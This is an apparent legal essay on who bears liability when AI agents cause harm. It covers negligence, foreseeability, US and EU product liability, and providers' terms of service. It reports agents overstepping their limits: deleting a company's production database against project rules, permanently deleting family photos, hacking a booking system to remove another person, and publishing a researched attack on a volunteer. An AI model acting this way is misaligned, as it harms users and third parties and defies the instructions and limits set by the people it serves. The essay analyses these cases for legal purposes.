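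PocketOS's customers, mostly car-rental firms, had no record of who was arriving to collect cars. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), and the lost data came back within days. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, but *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane.

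Crane had done much of what a careful customer might do. He had chosen a leading model, and the project's written rules told the agent not to guess. Asked afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. (Its explanation of why it broke them deserves less weight, since a model can write a plausible story about its own behaviour after the event.)

Responsibility for the access token is harder to judge. Someone at PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane says that nothing warned them it could also delete databases and that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed. But he concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick when creating one, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much power. On either account, a reasonable engineer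 could have missed the danger, but could also have been expected to check what the token allowed before leaving it where an agent could read it.

Crane's case is weaker on backups. By his own account, Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume would delete the backups stored with it, and his most recent separate copy was three months old. A company that holds other firms' bookings should know to keep a recent copy elsewhere. We wouldn't expect the same of somebody who runs a website for their allotment society. A newer copy wouldn't have stopped the deletion, and Railway eventually recovered the data, so the main effect of Crane's omission was probably a longer outage.

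Expertise can also increase the danger. Engineers know more about the risks than lay users do, but they also give an agent more to destroy. In the course of their work they collect keys to live databases, which lay users seldom have stored in a file.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that customers now have 48 hours to reverse a deletion command sent by software, as they already did for deletions made through its website. This protects careless and careful customers alike, which no written rule to the agent could do.

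### How specifically a user must foresee the harm

The AI agent that attacked Shambaugh had a blog, so its operator could have foreseen that it might post something offensive. A researched attack on a named volunteer was much harder to predict. Whether the harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically we describe it, and the courts don't apply an entirely consistent rule.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was burned in an explosion. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but burns from the lamps were foreseeable, and his claim succeeded. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. Someone might have foreseen burns from the splash, but the cover caused a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about, and the liquid erupted a minute or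 two later. The man it burned lost his case. Both claimants were burned, but the second court evidently described the danger more narrowly.

The Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. If a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on somebody's toe, the hunter isn't liable for the injury, because handing over the gun was careless due to the risk of a shooting. For AI agents, this means identifying what was wrong with the user's decision before asking what the user should have foreseen.

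Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that agents disrupt this whole area of law. In their account, courts can usually assign responsibility for AI if the user closely controls the output or the maker can foresee the harm. Agents weaken both conditions because their behaviour is partly random, changes as they interact with a user, and adapts to new settings. Courts may then blame whoever is closest, such as a non-expert who relies on AI-generated code and faces liability for security flaws they couldn't have detected. Mukherjee and Chang would stop trying to separate human from machine contributions and use strict or no-fault schemes that put the burden on whoever was best able to control the risk beforehand.

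Other scholars think the problem is more manageable. Yao discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody could have predicted a particular one. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can be used to divide fault among several parties, and would use the log for that. Mukherjee and Chang object to relying on logs because logs record a system's inputs and outputs, not how it adapted in between.

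Lior's argument works better against companies than against lay users. If it were enough to foresee that agents sometimes misbehave, Alice would be liable for the hacking, which would in effect be strict liability. But Mukherjee and Chang exaggerate how much a court needs to know. A court can find a dog's owner careless without explaining why the dog bit, and it can find that a user took too few precautions without tracing every idea to its source. Their non-expert couldn't have found the security flaws, but if the code would handle customers' card details, a reasonable person would have asked somebody to check it.

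The fairest way to judge lay users is by the harm that their own decisions made obviously possible. Turning off the heating in January makes frozen pipes possible, however the agent reached that decision. Letting an agent publish unsupervised makes false and hurtful posts possible, though the user may not foresee the victim or the wording. Alice asked for a place in a class and told her agent to check before doing anything serious. Neither decision made hacking an obvious danger, so a court should probably find that she wasn't negligent, even though California's AB 316 would stop her from blaming the agent's autonomy alone.

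### Duties that come with a role

Some people have duties because of their role in using AI, regardless of what they personally know. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were postponed in 2026 and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

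As the first section explained, a private individual who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer. Whether someone is a deployer therefore depends on what they use the AI for. A café owner who uses an agent to shortlist job applicants is a deployer, but she isn't one when she uses the same agent to plan her holiday. She may have no more training in using an agent for hiring than for planning a holiday, but the applicants can't protect themselves from her inexperience.

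From February 2025, the Act also required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding needed to use AI sensibly, taking account of each person's knowledge and experience. The rule covered ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. The European Commission later proposed replacing this duty with official encouragement, and the 2026 amendments softened the rule. It has never required private individuals to become AI-literate.

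A deployer that breaks the Act isn't automatically liable to the people it harms. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the Act sets duties in advance and leaves civil liability to other laws. A national court might still treat a breach as evidence of carelessness, particularly if a company gave an agent to an untrained employee who had nobody to consult. The company decides who uses the agent and what they are taught about it, even when an employee types the harmful request.

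## Product liability and foreseeable misuse

If Alice wasn't negligent, the strangers whose data leaked might seek compensation from the company that built her agent. Product liability law lets people claim for harm from defective products, often without proving that anybody was careless. The user's conduct still matters, because a maker's design or warnings must allow for foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the instructions that the maker should expect, including some foolish use.

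### Three kinds of defect

American law distinguishes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, like the one ladder in ten thousand that leaves the factory with a cracked rung. The maker is liable to the person who falls, however good its inspections were. Misuse doesn't necessarily change this. Dining chairs aren't for standing on, but people stand on them to change light bulbs, so the maker would usually be liable if a flawed leg gave way.

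Copies of a program are practically identical, so manufacturing defects in software are rare, though a corrupted update might count as one. A harder case is an agent that tidies folders properly 999 times and deletes one on the thousandth. The user might argue that the thousandth run is a manufacturing defect, like a cracked rung on a single ladder. A court would probably treat it as a design problem instead, because every copy of the agent has the same tendency to behave differently from run to run.

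A design defect affects every copy of a product. As Gabison and Xian note, courts often examine design defect claims much as they would negligence claims, by considering what other designs were available. Under the Third Restatement, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For example, a mower has a design defect if its blade keeps spinning after the user lets go, because a cheap switch could stop it.

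Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under this test, a lay user's misunderstanding can be evidence of a defect, especially if the maker's advertising encouraged it. But California's courts reserve the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and most people have little experience with agents.

A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that isn't obvious. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a 15-year-old girl poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it, and the flame burned a friend standing nearby. The bottle carried no warning that the cologne was flammable. Maryland's highest court restored the jury's verdict in the friend's favour. It was enough that Fabergé could foresee a flammable liquid sold for home use eventually coming near a flame, even if it couldn't foresee someone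 pouring it over a candle.

### How a user's mistakes affect the claim

A user who misuses a product in a foreseeable way can usually still claim compensation, but may receive less. In most American states, someone who loses $10,000 and bears 30% of the fault would recover $7,000. Many states also refuse any payment to a claimant whose share of the fault reaches or passes half.

The older Second Restatement instead let users who merely failed to notice a defect keep their whole claim, but barred claims by those who knew of the danger and unreasonably carried on. That distinction suits lay users of agents quite well, since it would protect someone who didn't realise that the agent had misread a request, but not someone who typed "carry on" after the agent clearly reported a problem.

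Unforeseeable misuse can defeat a claim. In *Daniell v. Ford* (1984), a woman had shut herself in the boot of her car, intending to end her life, and spent nine days there. She argued that the boot should have opened from the inside, but the court rejected her claim because Ford had no reason to foresee such a use. After several children later died in car boots, American regulators required new cars to have a release handle inside the boot from September 2001. Makers have to foresee more kinds of misuse as the record of accidents grows, and that record is growing quickly for AI agents.

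A user may also remove a safeguard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. New York law generally protects a maker from design claims once someone has substantially altered a safe product, but the court held that the maker might still have a duty to warn. A user who turns off approval prompts resembles the employer, except that the provider supplied the option to turn them off. New York courts give less protection to makers that designed a product to run without its guard.

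### A tool that accepts any sentence

The controls of a conventional tool show roughly what it is for, so a person who lifts a lawnmower to trim a hedge is plainly misusing it. A text box gives no such indication, and the provider invites people to type whatever they want. Someone who types "free up some space on this computer" is therefore using the product as the provider intended. On this argument, a vague or naive instruction is ordinary use, and the provider can't dismiss it as misuse when the agent deletes the wrong folder.

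Providers also have unusually good evidence of how people use their products. A ladder company rarely sees customers use its ladders, but an AI company can study its customers' requests, as Anthropic has done, and can test vague instructions before release, as Ji and colleagues did. It would therefore struggle to persuade a court that it did not know people gave vague instructions.

Gabison and Xian describe an economic argument for holding providers liable, which is that the law should place liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. A provider can protect every customer at once by adding a check to the agent. Without the check, each customer would have to learn about the danger separately, often by having an accident.

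An obvious objection is that if an agent accepts every instruction, every instruction is foreseeable, so foreseeability no longer limits the provider's liability. The provider would become an insurer for whatever its customers did with the agent. Gabison and Xian point out that providers can't anticipate how people will deploy their agents and may not want to accept risks they can't quantify. Careful customers might pay higher prices to cover careless ones, and some providers might withdraw useful products.

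A provider can guard against serious damage without listing every possible request, which nobody could do. Most of the serious damage an agent can do comes from a few kinds of action, such as deleting, paying, sending, publishing and changing who has access to an account. A provider can put a check on deletion without predicting which sentence will lead to it. This works less well for an agent with a command line, which offers countless ways to delete a file. In that case, the provider may have to confine the agent to certain folders or to a copy of the files.

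Foreseeing a harm isn't enough to make a company liable for it. The claimant must still show that the product should have been safer. A knife maker, for example, knows that some customers will cut themselves, but nobody can make a knife that cuts food and can't cut people.

The man whose agent turned off his heating in January had told it to save as much money as it could. Many ordinary thermostats have a frost setting that stops pipes from freezing. An agent without one is less safe than a cheap thermostat, and the vagueness of the man's request is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

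Suppose a woman tells her agent to send her new address to everyone in her contacts, forgetting that they include a man she moved to get away from. The provider can foresee that messages will sometimes reach the wrong people, and it can show her the list of recipients before sending. It can do very little beyond that, because only she knows which contact is dangerous.

The argument from the text box therefore justifies treating vague requests as ordinary use, but it doesn't make providers liable for every resulting harm. The main limit on their liability is that a safer design must have been available at a reasonable cost.

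### When a warning is enough

Under the Second Restatement, a seller who gave an adequate warning could assume that buyers would read and follow it. But under the Third Restatement, a warning that leaves much of a danger in place is not enough if the maker can reasonably design the danger out of the product, partly because users may be inattentive. The evidence that people stop reading approval prompts supports the Third Restatement's approach.

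A warning is more acceptable when a safer design would spoil the product and the user can do something about the danger. An agent that sorts email has to read it, but when the user connects an account, the provider can state that the agent will see every message, including those from a doctor or a lawyer. The user can then choose a different account. A user can't make that kind of choice based on a general warning that "AI can make mistakes".

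For spending, a design change is usually better. A default limit of £100 that the user must deliberately raise works even when the user is asleep. Because the limit costs the provider little, a company that left it out would have trouble defending a grocery agent that spent £4,000. But a spending limit may not stop an agent from making promises, as Heyneman's case showed.

Confirmation requests suit irreversible steps, such as signing a contract or publishing a post. A request is partly a warning because it depends on the user's attention, and it becomes less effective if the provider asks about everything. Requests should be rare, specific ("This commits you to pay 24,000 francs") and made before the agent commits the user.

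For deletions, an undo function is better than either, because it protects people who have already made the mistake. Personal computers have moved unwanted files to a recycling bin for decades. If Davidov's agent had done so instead of running a command that permanently deletes files, he could have restored the photographs.

A claimant who can point to a safer design already in use has a strong argument. When the agent wiped PocketOS's database, Railway already let customers undo deletions made through its website, so an undo was evidently feasible. Railway's later decision to extend the undo to commands sent by software would be weaker evidence in an American court. The federal rules of evidence generally don't allow later improvements as proof of a defect, because that could discourage companies from making them.

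### Rules for people with training

A maker doesn't always have to warn people who ought to know the danger already. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician blamed his lung disease on a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets very hot. The California Supreme Court held that the maker had no duty to warn him, because technicians with his training should have known about the gas. This sophisticated-user rule depends on what people in the trade generally know, so it applies even to a technician who didn't know about the danger.

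The learned-intermediary rule covers products that reach people through an expert. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to prescribe. The patient relies on the doctor to pass on the relevant warnings.

Neither rule fits most lay users, who have no relevant training and no expert between them and the agent. New Jersey's highest court recognised a similar problem in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), when it declined to let a drug company rely on the doctor alone to warn patients after advertising a contraceptive directly to women. AI providers also advertise agents to the public.

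The rules fit some workplaces better. If a company's IT department chooses an agent and sets its permissions, a provider could reasonably direct detailed warnings to that department. The provider also needn't explain to a systems administrator that "rm -rf" deletes files permanently. But people know much less about how agents misread instructions, and even Anthropic's professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Both rules also mainly concern warnings, so an expert who needed no warning could still complain that the agent had no way to undo a deletion.

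### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction. Older products remain under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. For example, an update that let an existing chatbot make payments might bring it under the new directive.

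The directive establishes that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the provider's. Where the agent runs, which was so important in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, therefore makes no difference here. Manufacturers are liable even if they are not at fault, and a company that puts its own brand on another firm's agent counts as a manufacturer too, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises.

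Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. The directive gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who approves an agent's fiftieth permission request without reading it seems a close parallel.

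Two further points help users of agents. A provider can't protect itself by listing everything that might go wrong, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so unpredictability is a poor defence for the company that built Alice's agent, even though it may excuse Alice.

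A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This "development risk" defence looks weak for an agent that oversteps a vague instruction, since researchers have published many tests showing that agents do so. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft law omits the defence.

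### Proving a defect under the directive

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and require the company to present it clearly. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules partly address Yao's worry that the company facing a claim controls the records.

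The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. The European Parliament and Council give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction. An agent that deletes a folder the user told it to keep might also qualify. The malfunction is less obvious if the user forgot to mention the folder, so a clear instruction still makes a claim easier to win.

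If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone suing over an AI system can rely on this rule without explaining how the system works. The company can try to rebut each presumption and can ask for the claimant's evidence, which might include the user's prompts and earlier conversations with the agent.

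The company's liability may shrink or disappear if the injured person was also at fault, for example by failing to install a safety update. A user might prove that an agent was defective and still lose part of the compensation, because an instruction can be both foreseeable and careless. For example, a folder might hold the user's only copy of some photographs. If the agent warns that it can't restore the folder and the user tells it to clear the folder anyway, a court could well reduce the user's compensation.

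### The losses it excludes

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Injury includes psychological harm if a doctor recognises it. The table applies these limits to the main cases discussed so far, assuming that each happened in the EU under the new rules and that the agent was defective.

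| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Davidov's family photographs | Yes, in principle | Private data, though there is no material loss if the owner gets the files back at no cost |
| The flat below the frozen pipe | Yes | Damage to a private person's property |
| Heyneman's payment for Davos | No | Purely financial loss |
| The strangers' data in Alice's case | No | A privacy breach, which comes under data protection law |
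| PocketOS's database | No | Business data belonging to a company |

The directive would therefore help in only two of the five cases, even though agents are especially likely to cause the kinds of loss it excludes. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's announcement on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting financial losses. Other laws, such as contract or data protection law, may still provide compensation.

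Even when a loss is covered, compensation may be small. Fifteen years of family photographs have hardly any market value. The owner can claim the cost of restoring them, but compensation for distress depends on national law.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This may protect the volunteers behind a program such as OpenClaw. Someone injured by an OpenClaw agent might still have a claim against the company that supplied its language model, if the model was defective.

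An agent's user can also be the defendant in a product liability claim. Alex Januschewsky has worked in communications since 1989 and now builds software by instructing Claude Code. In December 2026, users were about to start testing RockerMail, the first of these apps meant for other people. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) warns small businesses that anyone who offers an app commercially will be liable for its defects, even if they were not at fault. Someone who can't read code could therefore owe compensation for an agent's coding mistake, however carefully they worded the request.

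### National laws and the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs and twelve other countries had drafts, by Reed Smith's count. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, tells German readers that they can claim for defective apps and lost data from 9 December.

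Austria was late in implementing the directive, and on 4 December Januschewsky found that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until Austria implements the directive, an Austrian whose agent deletes the family photographs generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim might be able to claim against the state for its delay.

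The national laws also differ in some details. For example, Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants there to rely on the presumptions. The directive doesn't clearly permit this change, so courts may have to decide whether the wording is valid.

In the UK, only Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods" and electricity. Lawyers disagree about whether downloaded or online software counts as goods, so a user in Northern Ireland may soon have a much clearer claim than one in Great Britain.

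The EU has no equivalent law for fault-based claims. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament was divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

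### Whether software is a product in the United States

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible property but also includes other things distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have been reluctant to include ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be.

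*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known product liability case about AI. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son took his own life following months of conversations with its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

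The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. No jury considered the evidence, and no appeals court will review the ruling, which doesn't bind other judges. Still, its reasoning seems to apply more easily to agents than to chatbots, because an agent can run a command that wipes a folder, rather than only express ideas that somebody might accept or reject.

Gabison and Xian, however, observe that software has features of both products and services, and that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. People harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence, so victims could, oddly, find it harder to rely on strict liability the more an agent does by itself. But agents still resemble products in that a provider sells the same agent to everybody and doesn't study each customer's needs as an accountant would.

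Even if courts treat agents as products, claimants may have to prove that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that judges who regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Anat Lior thinks claimants can still succeed even though AI is opaque. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she argues, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

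### Harm to the user and harm to other people

The effect of a user's carelessness depends on who suffers the loss. If the user is the claimant, it can reduce or defeat the claim. If the victim is someone else, it would be unfair to reduce the victim's compensation because of an instruction they didn't write. In *Moran*, for example, someone other than the claimant had poured the cologne.

The directive follows this principle. An injured person's own fault can reduce the provider's liability, but a third party's act can't. If the agent was defective and the burst pipe does £10,000 of damage to the flat below, the neighbour can claim the full amount from the provider, even though the man upstairs gave a reckless instruction. The provider may then be able to recover part of it from him under national law.

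The same distinction can apply within a household. Davidov was organising his wife's computer. If some of the files were hers, her claim for them would be separate from his, and his hasty click would probably not reduce it unless the law treated her as responsible for what he did.

Some American states let a victim collect the whole loss from any party at fault, while others make each party pay only its own share. If a jury in one of the latter states put 60% of the blame on the provider and 40% on the man upstairs, the neighbour would have to pursue him for her remaining £4,000, and would go without it if he had no money. His wording would then matter a great deal to her, because it could affect how much of her loss she had to collect from him.

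Axios reports a real case much like Alice's. A man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place would probably get no compensation under product liability law in Europe or America, which usually doesn't cover losses without injury or property damage.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

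The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The threat of paying compensation gives companies a reason to test their agents, and courts can adapt to new accidents faster than regulators can write rules.

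But the policy works only if victims can win. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He may be too pessimistic about negligence claims against providers, which don't depend on the agent having a guilty mind. Still, someone who has lost a few thousand dollars has little reason to spend years establishing whether an agent is a product.

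Members of Congress have proposed several ways to strengthen such claims:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims in federal court |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents (2026) | Impose liability on developers that don't reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack |
| Representative Trahan's draft (2026) | Make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care |

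Trahan's draft comes closest to treating providers as insurers, which they fear, because liability would no longer depend on whether the developer could have done better. The Hawley and Murphy bill is narrower but closely fits Alice's case, since an agent that breaks into a cloud service to book a class has shown a skill it didn't need to use. Under either proposal, the developer's liability would depend much less on how Alice worded her request. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

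## What terms of service assign to users

Companies can use contracts to assign who pays when an agent goes wrong, without waiting for Congress or the courts to decide. Alice almost certainly accepted a contract with her agent's provider before she typed her first request. Such contracts can shift a loss between the parties, but they bind only the people who agreed to them. Whether they also make a user more to blame is a separate question.

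### Responsibility for what the agent does

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025, make users responsible for everything they type "and all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on their behalf, such as changing files or using other systems. The clause makes no exception for actions the user had forbidden or could not have expected. Users also promise that directing Claude to act won't break any law. If Alice's agent had come with these terms, she would have been responsible for the hacking under the contract, despite her standing instruction to ask first.

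OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on agents, including "dots", the personal assistants that OpenAI launched in September. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and are responsible for what it does and shares. They must also set clear instructions and appropriate limits, review its actions and messages, watch their accounts and report payment errors promptly. The required oversight depends on the task and its possible consequences, so a dot that collects recipes needs less oversight than one that pays bills. This standard is more reasonable than a flat rule, but lay users have to work out for themselves how much oversight is enough.

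OpenAI's advertising gives a different impression. *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, promises that they "find ways to help before you ask". Users can't write clear instructions for a task they haven't thought of. In some of these cases, they can still decide whether the dot acts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television has become cheaper since the user bought it, and starts a refund request only after the user approves. But the user is responsible for the dot's actions even when the dot thought of them.

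Google's terms for *Gemini Enterprise*, a business product, make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorising their access and supervising them, and for "all actions they perform". This arrangement is easier to justify for a company that can give the work to a trained employee than for a florist who works alone.

Google's *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026) announced that new disclaimers about AI outputs would apply to ordinary customers from 30 July, but only outside the European Economic Area (EEA). It also reminds parents that they are responsible for their child's activity on Google's services. A parent might therefore be responsible to Google for an instruction their ten-year-old typed.

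### Warnings and the duty to check

Anthropic warns in its terms that the AI's actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and tells users not to rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. This is sensible advice for answers, but a user can't check the result of a deletion until the files are gone, and people often miss dangerous commands even when asked to approve them first.

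OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) similarly require users to evaluate output before using or sharing it. When an agent both writes and sends an email, the user has no chance to do this unless they have set the agent to wait for their review.

In June 2026 a Munich court rejected Google's defence that users can check AI answers for themselves. The ruling concerned answers rather than actions and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Still, the defence seems even weaker for an action that takes effect before anyone can check it. Users' ability to check also does little to protect other people, such as someone defamed in an agent's email, who can't rely on the user to proofread it.

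### Quality, caps and indemnities

Three other kinds of clause affect how much the provider and the user owe each other. An "as is" clause means the provider makes no promises about the quality of the service. A liability cap limits what the provider owes the user. Under an indemnity, the user promises to cover the provider's losses, such as those from a stranger's lawsuit over something an agent did.

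These clauses vary by region as well as by company. Anthropic has one set of consumer terms for the EEA and Switzerland and another for the UK, while OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover all three.

| Terms for individual consumers | Promise about quality | Most the provider will owe the user | Indemnity from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US | None | Six months' fees or $100 | Yes |
| Anthropic, EEA, Switzerland and UK | None beyond the consumer's legal rights | Six months' fees or €100 (£100 in the UK), with exceptions | No |
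| OpenAI, outside Europe | None | Twelve months' fees or $100 | No |
| OpenAI, EEA, Switzerland and UK | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed cap | No |

Each company's liability cap is the greater of two amounts. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 from Anthropic in the US or $240 from OpenAI, even if the agent lost 15 years of photographs. OpenAI's terms outside Europe also exclude indirect losses, including lost data. Anthropic's US terms exclude direct and foreseeable losses as well, as far as the law allows.

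Anthropic's US terms require customers, even those who have done nothing wrong, to indemnify the company against claims related to their use of the service or its actions and to pay the company's reasonable legal fees. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, so a company can evidently sell agents to the public without requiring individuals to indemnify it.

Anthropic's European customers give no such indemnity, but the company could still bring a claim against them. Under its European terms, a user whose account is closed over a serious breach may be responsible for Anthropic's losses. The EEA version also requires users to ensure that directing Claude to act won't break the law. Anthropic might therefore argue that an agent's hacking put the user in breach, though it would have to show more than that the agent misbehaved.

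Under its European terms, OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the contract. A user could cite the published tests in which agents overstepped vague instructions to argue that a loss was foreseeable. But the clause making users responsible for their agents is also part of the European contract, and OpenAI's service terms prevail if the two conflict. A court would have to decide how to reconcile them, and EU and UK law both require courts to resolve doubts about the meaning of a consumer contract in the consumer's favour.

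The terms also determine where a user can bring a claim. In the US, OpenAI requires individual arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days, though users can still go to small claims court. Anthropic requires customers to sue in San Francisco, so someone in Maine with a $400 claim is unlikely to sue. European consumers can use their local courts.

### Six services from a European consumer's side

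*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined how typical such clauses are. The team collected the terms that an EU consumer would accept for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, which came to 21 documents in November 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them, such as who was liable for the output. A team member with experience of legal terms helped settle their disagreements.

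All six providers made users liable for what they typed and what the service produced, and none accepted liability for either. None promised accuracy or gave users guidance on meeting their responsibilities. All six could change the service without notice and could suspend or close the accounts of users who broke the rules. DeepSeek applied Chinese law wherever the user lived.

Pandit and colleagues argue that users can't fulfil these responsibilities, because the output also depends on a model they can't inspect and on hidden instructions that the provider adds to the user's. If the output breaks a rule, users can only reword the request and hope the next output doesn't. The argument applies at least as strongly to agents.

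The study covered generative AI services in general rather than agents, and it left out advertising. Its conclusion that many of the clauses are potentially unfair is a legal argument, not a ruling. Its tables may make European consumers' position look worse than it is, since a contract that assigns all liability for outputs to the user can still leave the user's legal rights intact. But a phrase such as "you may have legal rights", which Anthropic's European terms use, doesn't help someone who doesn't know what those rights are.

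### Terms set by banks and shops

Users also have contracts with the businesses their agents deal with, such as Amazon and JPMorgan Chase. Chase's rule about login details, mentioned earlier, is fairer in one respect than a provider's clause about all of an agent's actions, because it concerns a single decision that the customer controls and can understand without technical knowledge. Most people can see that giving an agent the login to their savings is riskier than giving it a prepaid card with $50 on it. But the rule treats customers who set careful limits the same as those who set none.

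American law may limit how much liability a bank's terms can assign to customers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers owe for unauthorised transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. That rule was written for people, such as a nephew who borrows a bank card, and it isn't settled whether it also applies to AI agents. A customer would have a better argument that a transfer was unauthorised if a fake website tricked the agent into paying a thief, because the customer never gave the thief access.

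Agents can also accept terms that their users never see. If an agent books a hotel room within its authority and ticks a box agreeing to a $300 cancellation fee, the user may well owe the fee under the American rules on electronic agents.

### Agreement without reading

People seldom read terms of service, and companies know it. Google (2026) opens its terms by conceding that "it's tempting to skip these Terms of Service". Reading such terms properly would take some effort, since ChatGPT's alone were spread over seven documents, according to *Terms of (Ab)Use*, the AI Accountability Lab's results page for a study by Pandit and colleagues.

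US courts rarely excuse people from a contract because they didn't read it. They ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that clearly showed agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software by clicking a button, and could see a reference to the licence only by scrolling further down the page. The court held that they had not agreed to the licence. Ticking a box marked "I agree" beside a visible link to the terms is usually enough, so most users of agents have probably legally accepted the terms.

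Ticking a box to accept terms of service is weak evidence of what the user knew, because the user may never have seen the terms' warning that the agent's actions could go wrong.

### Clauses that courts may refuse to enforce

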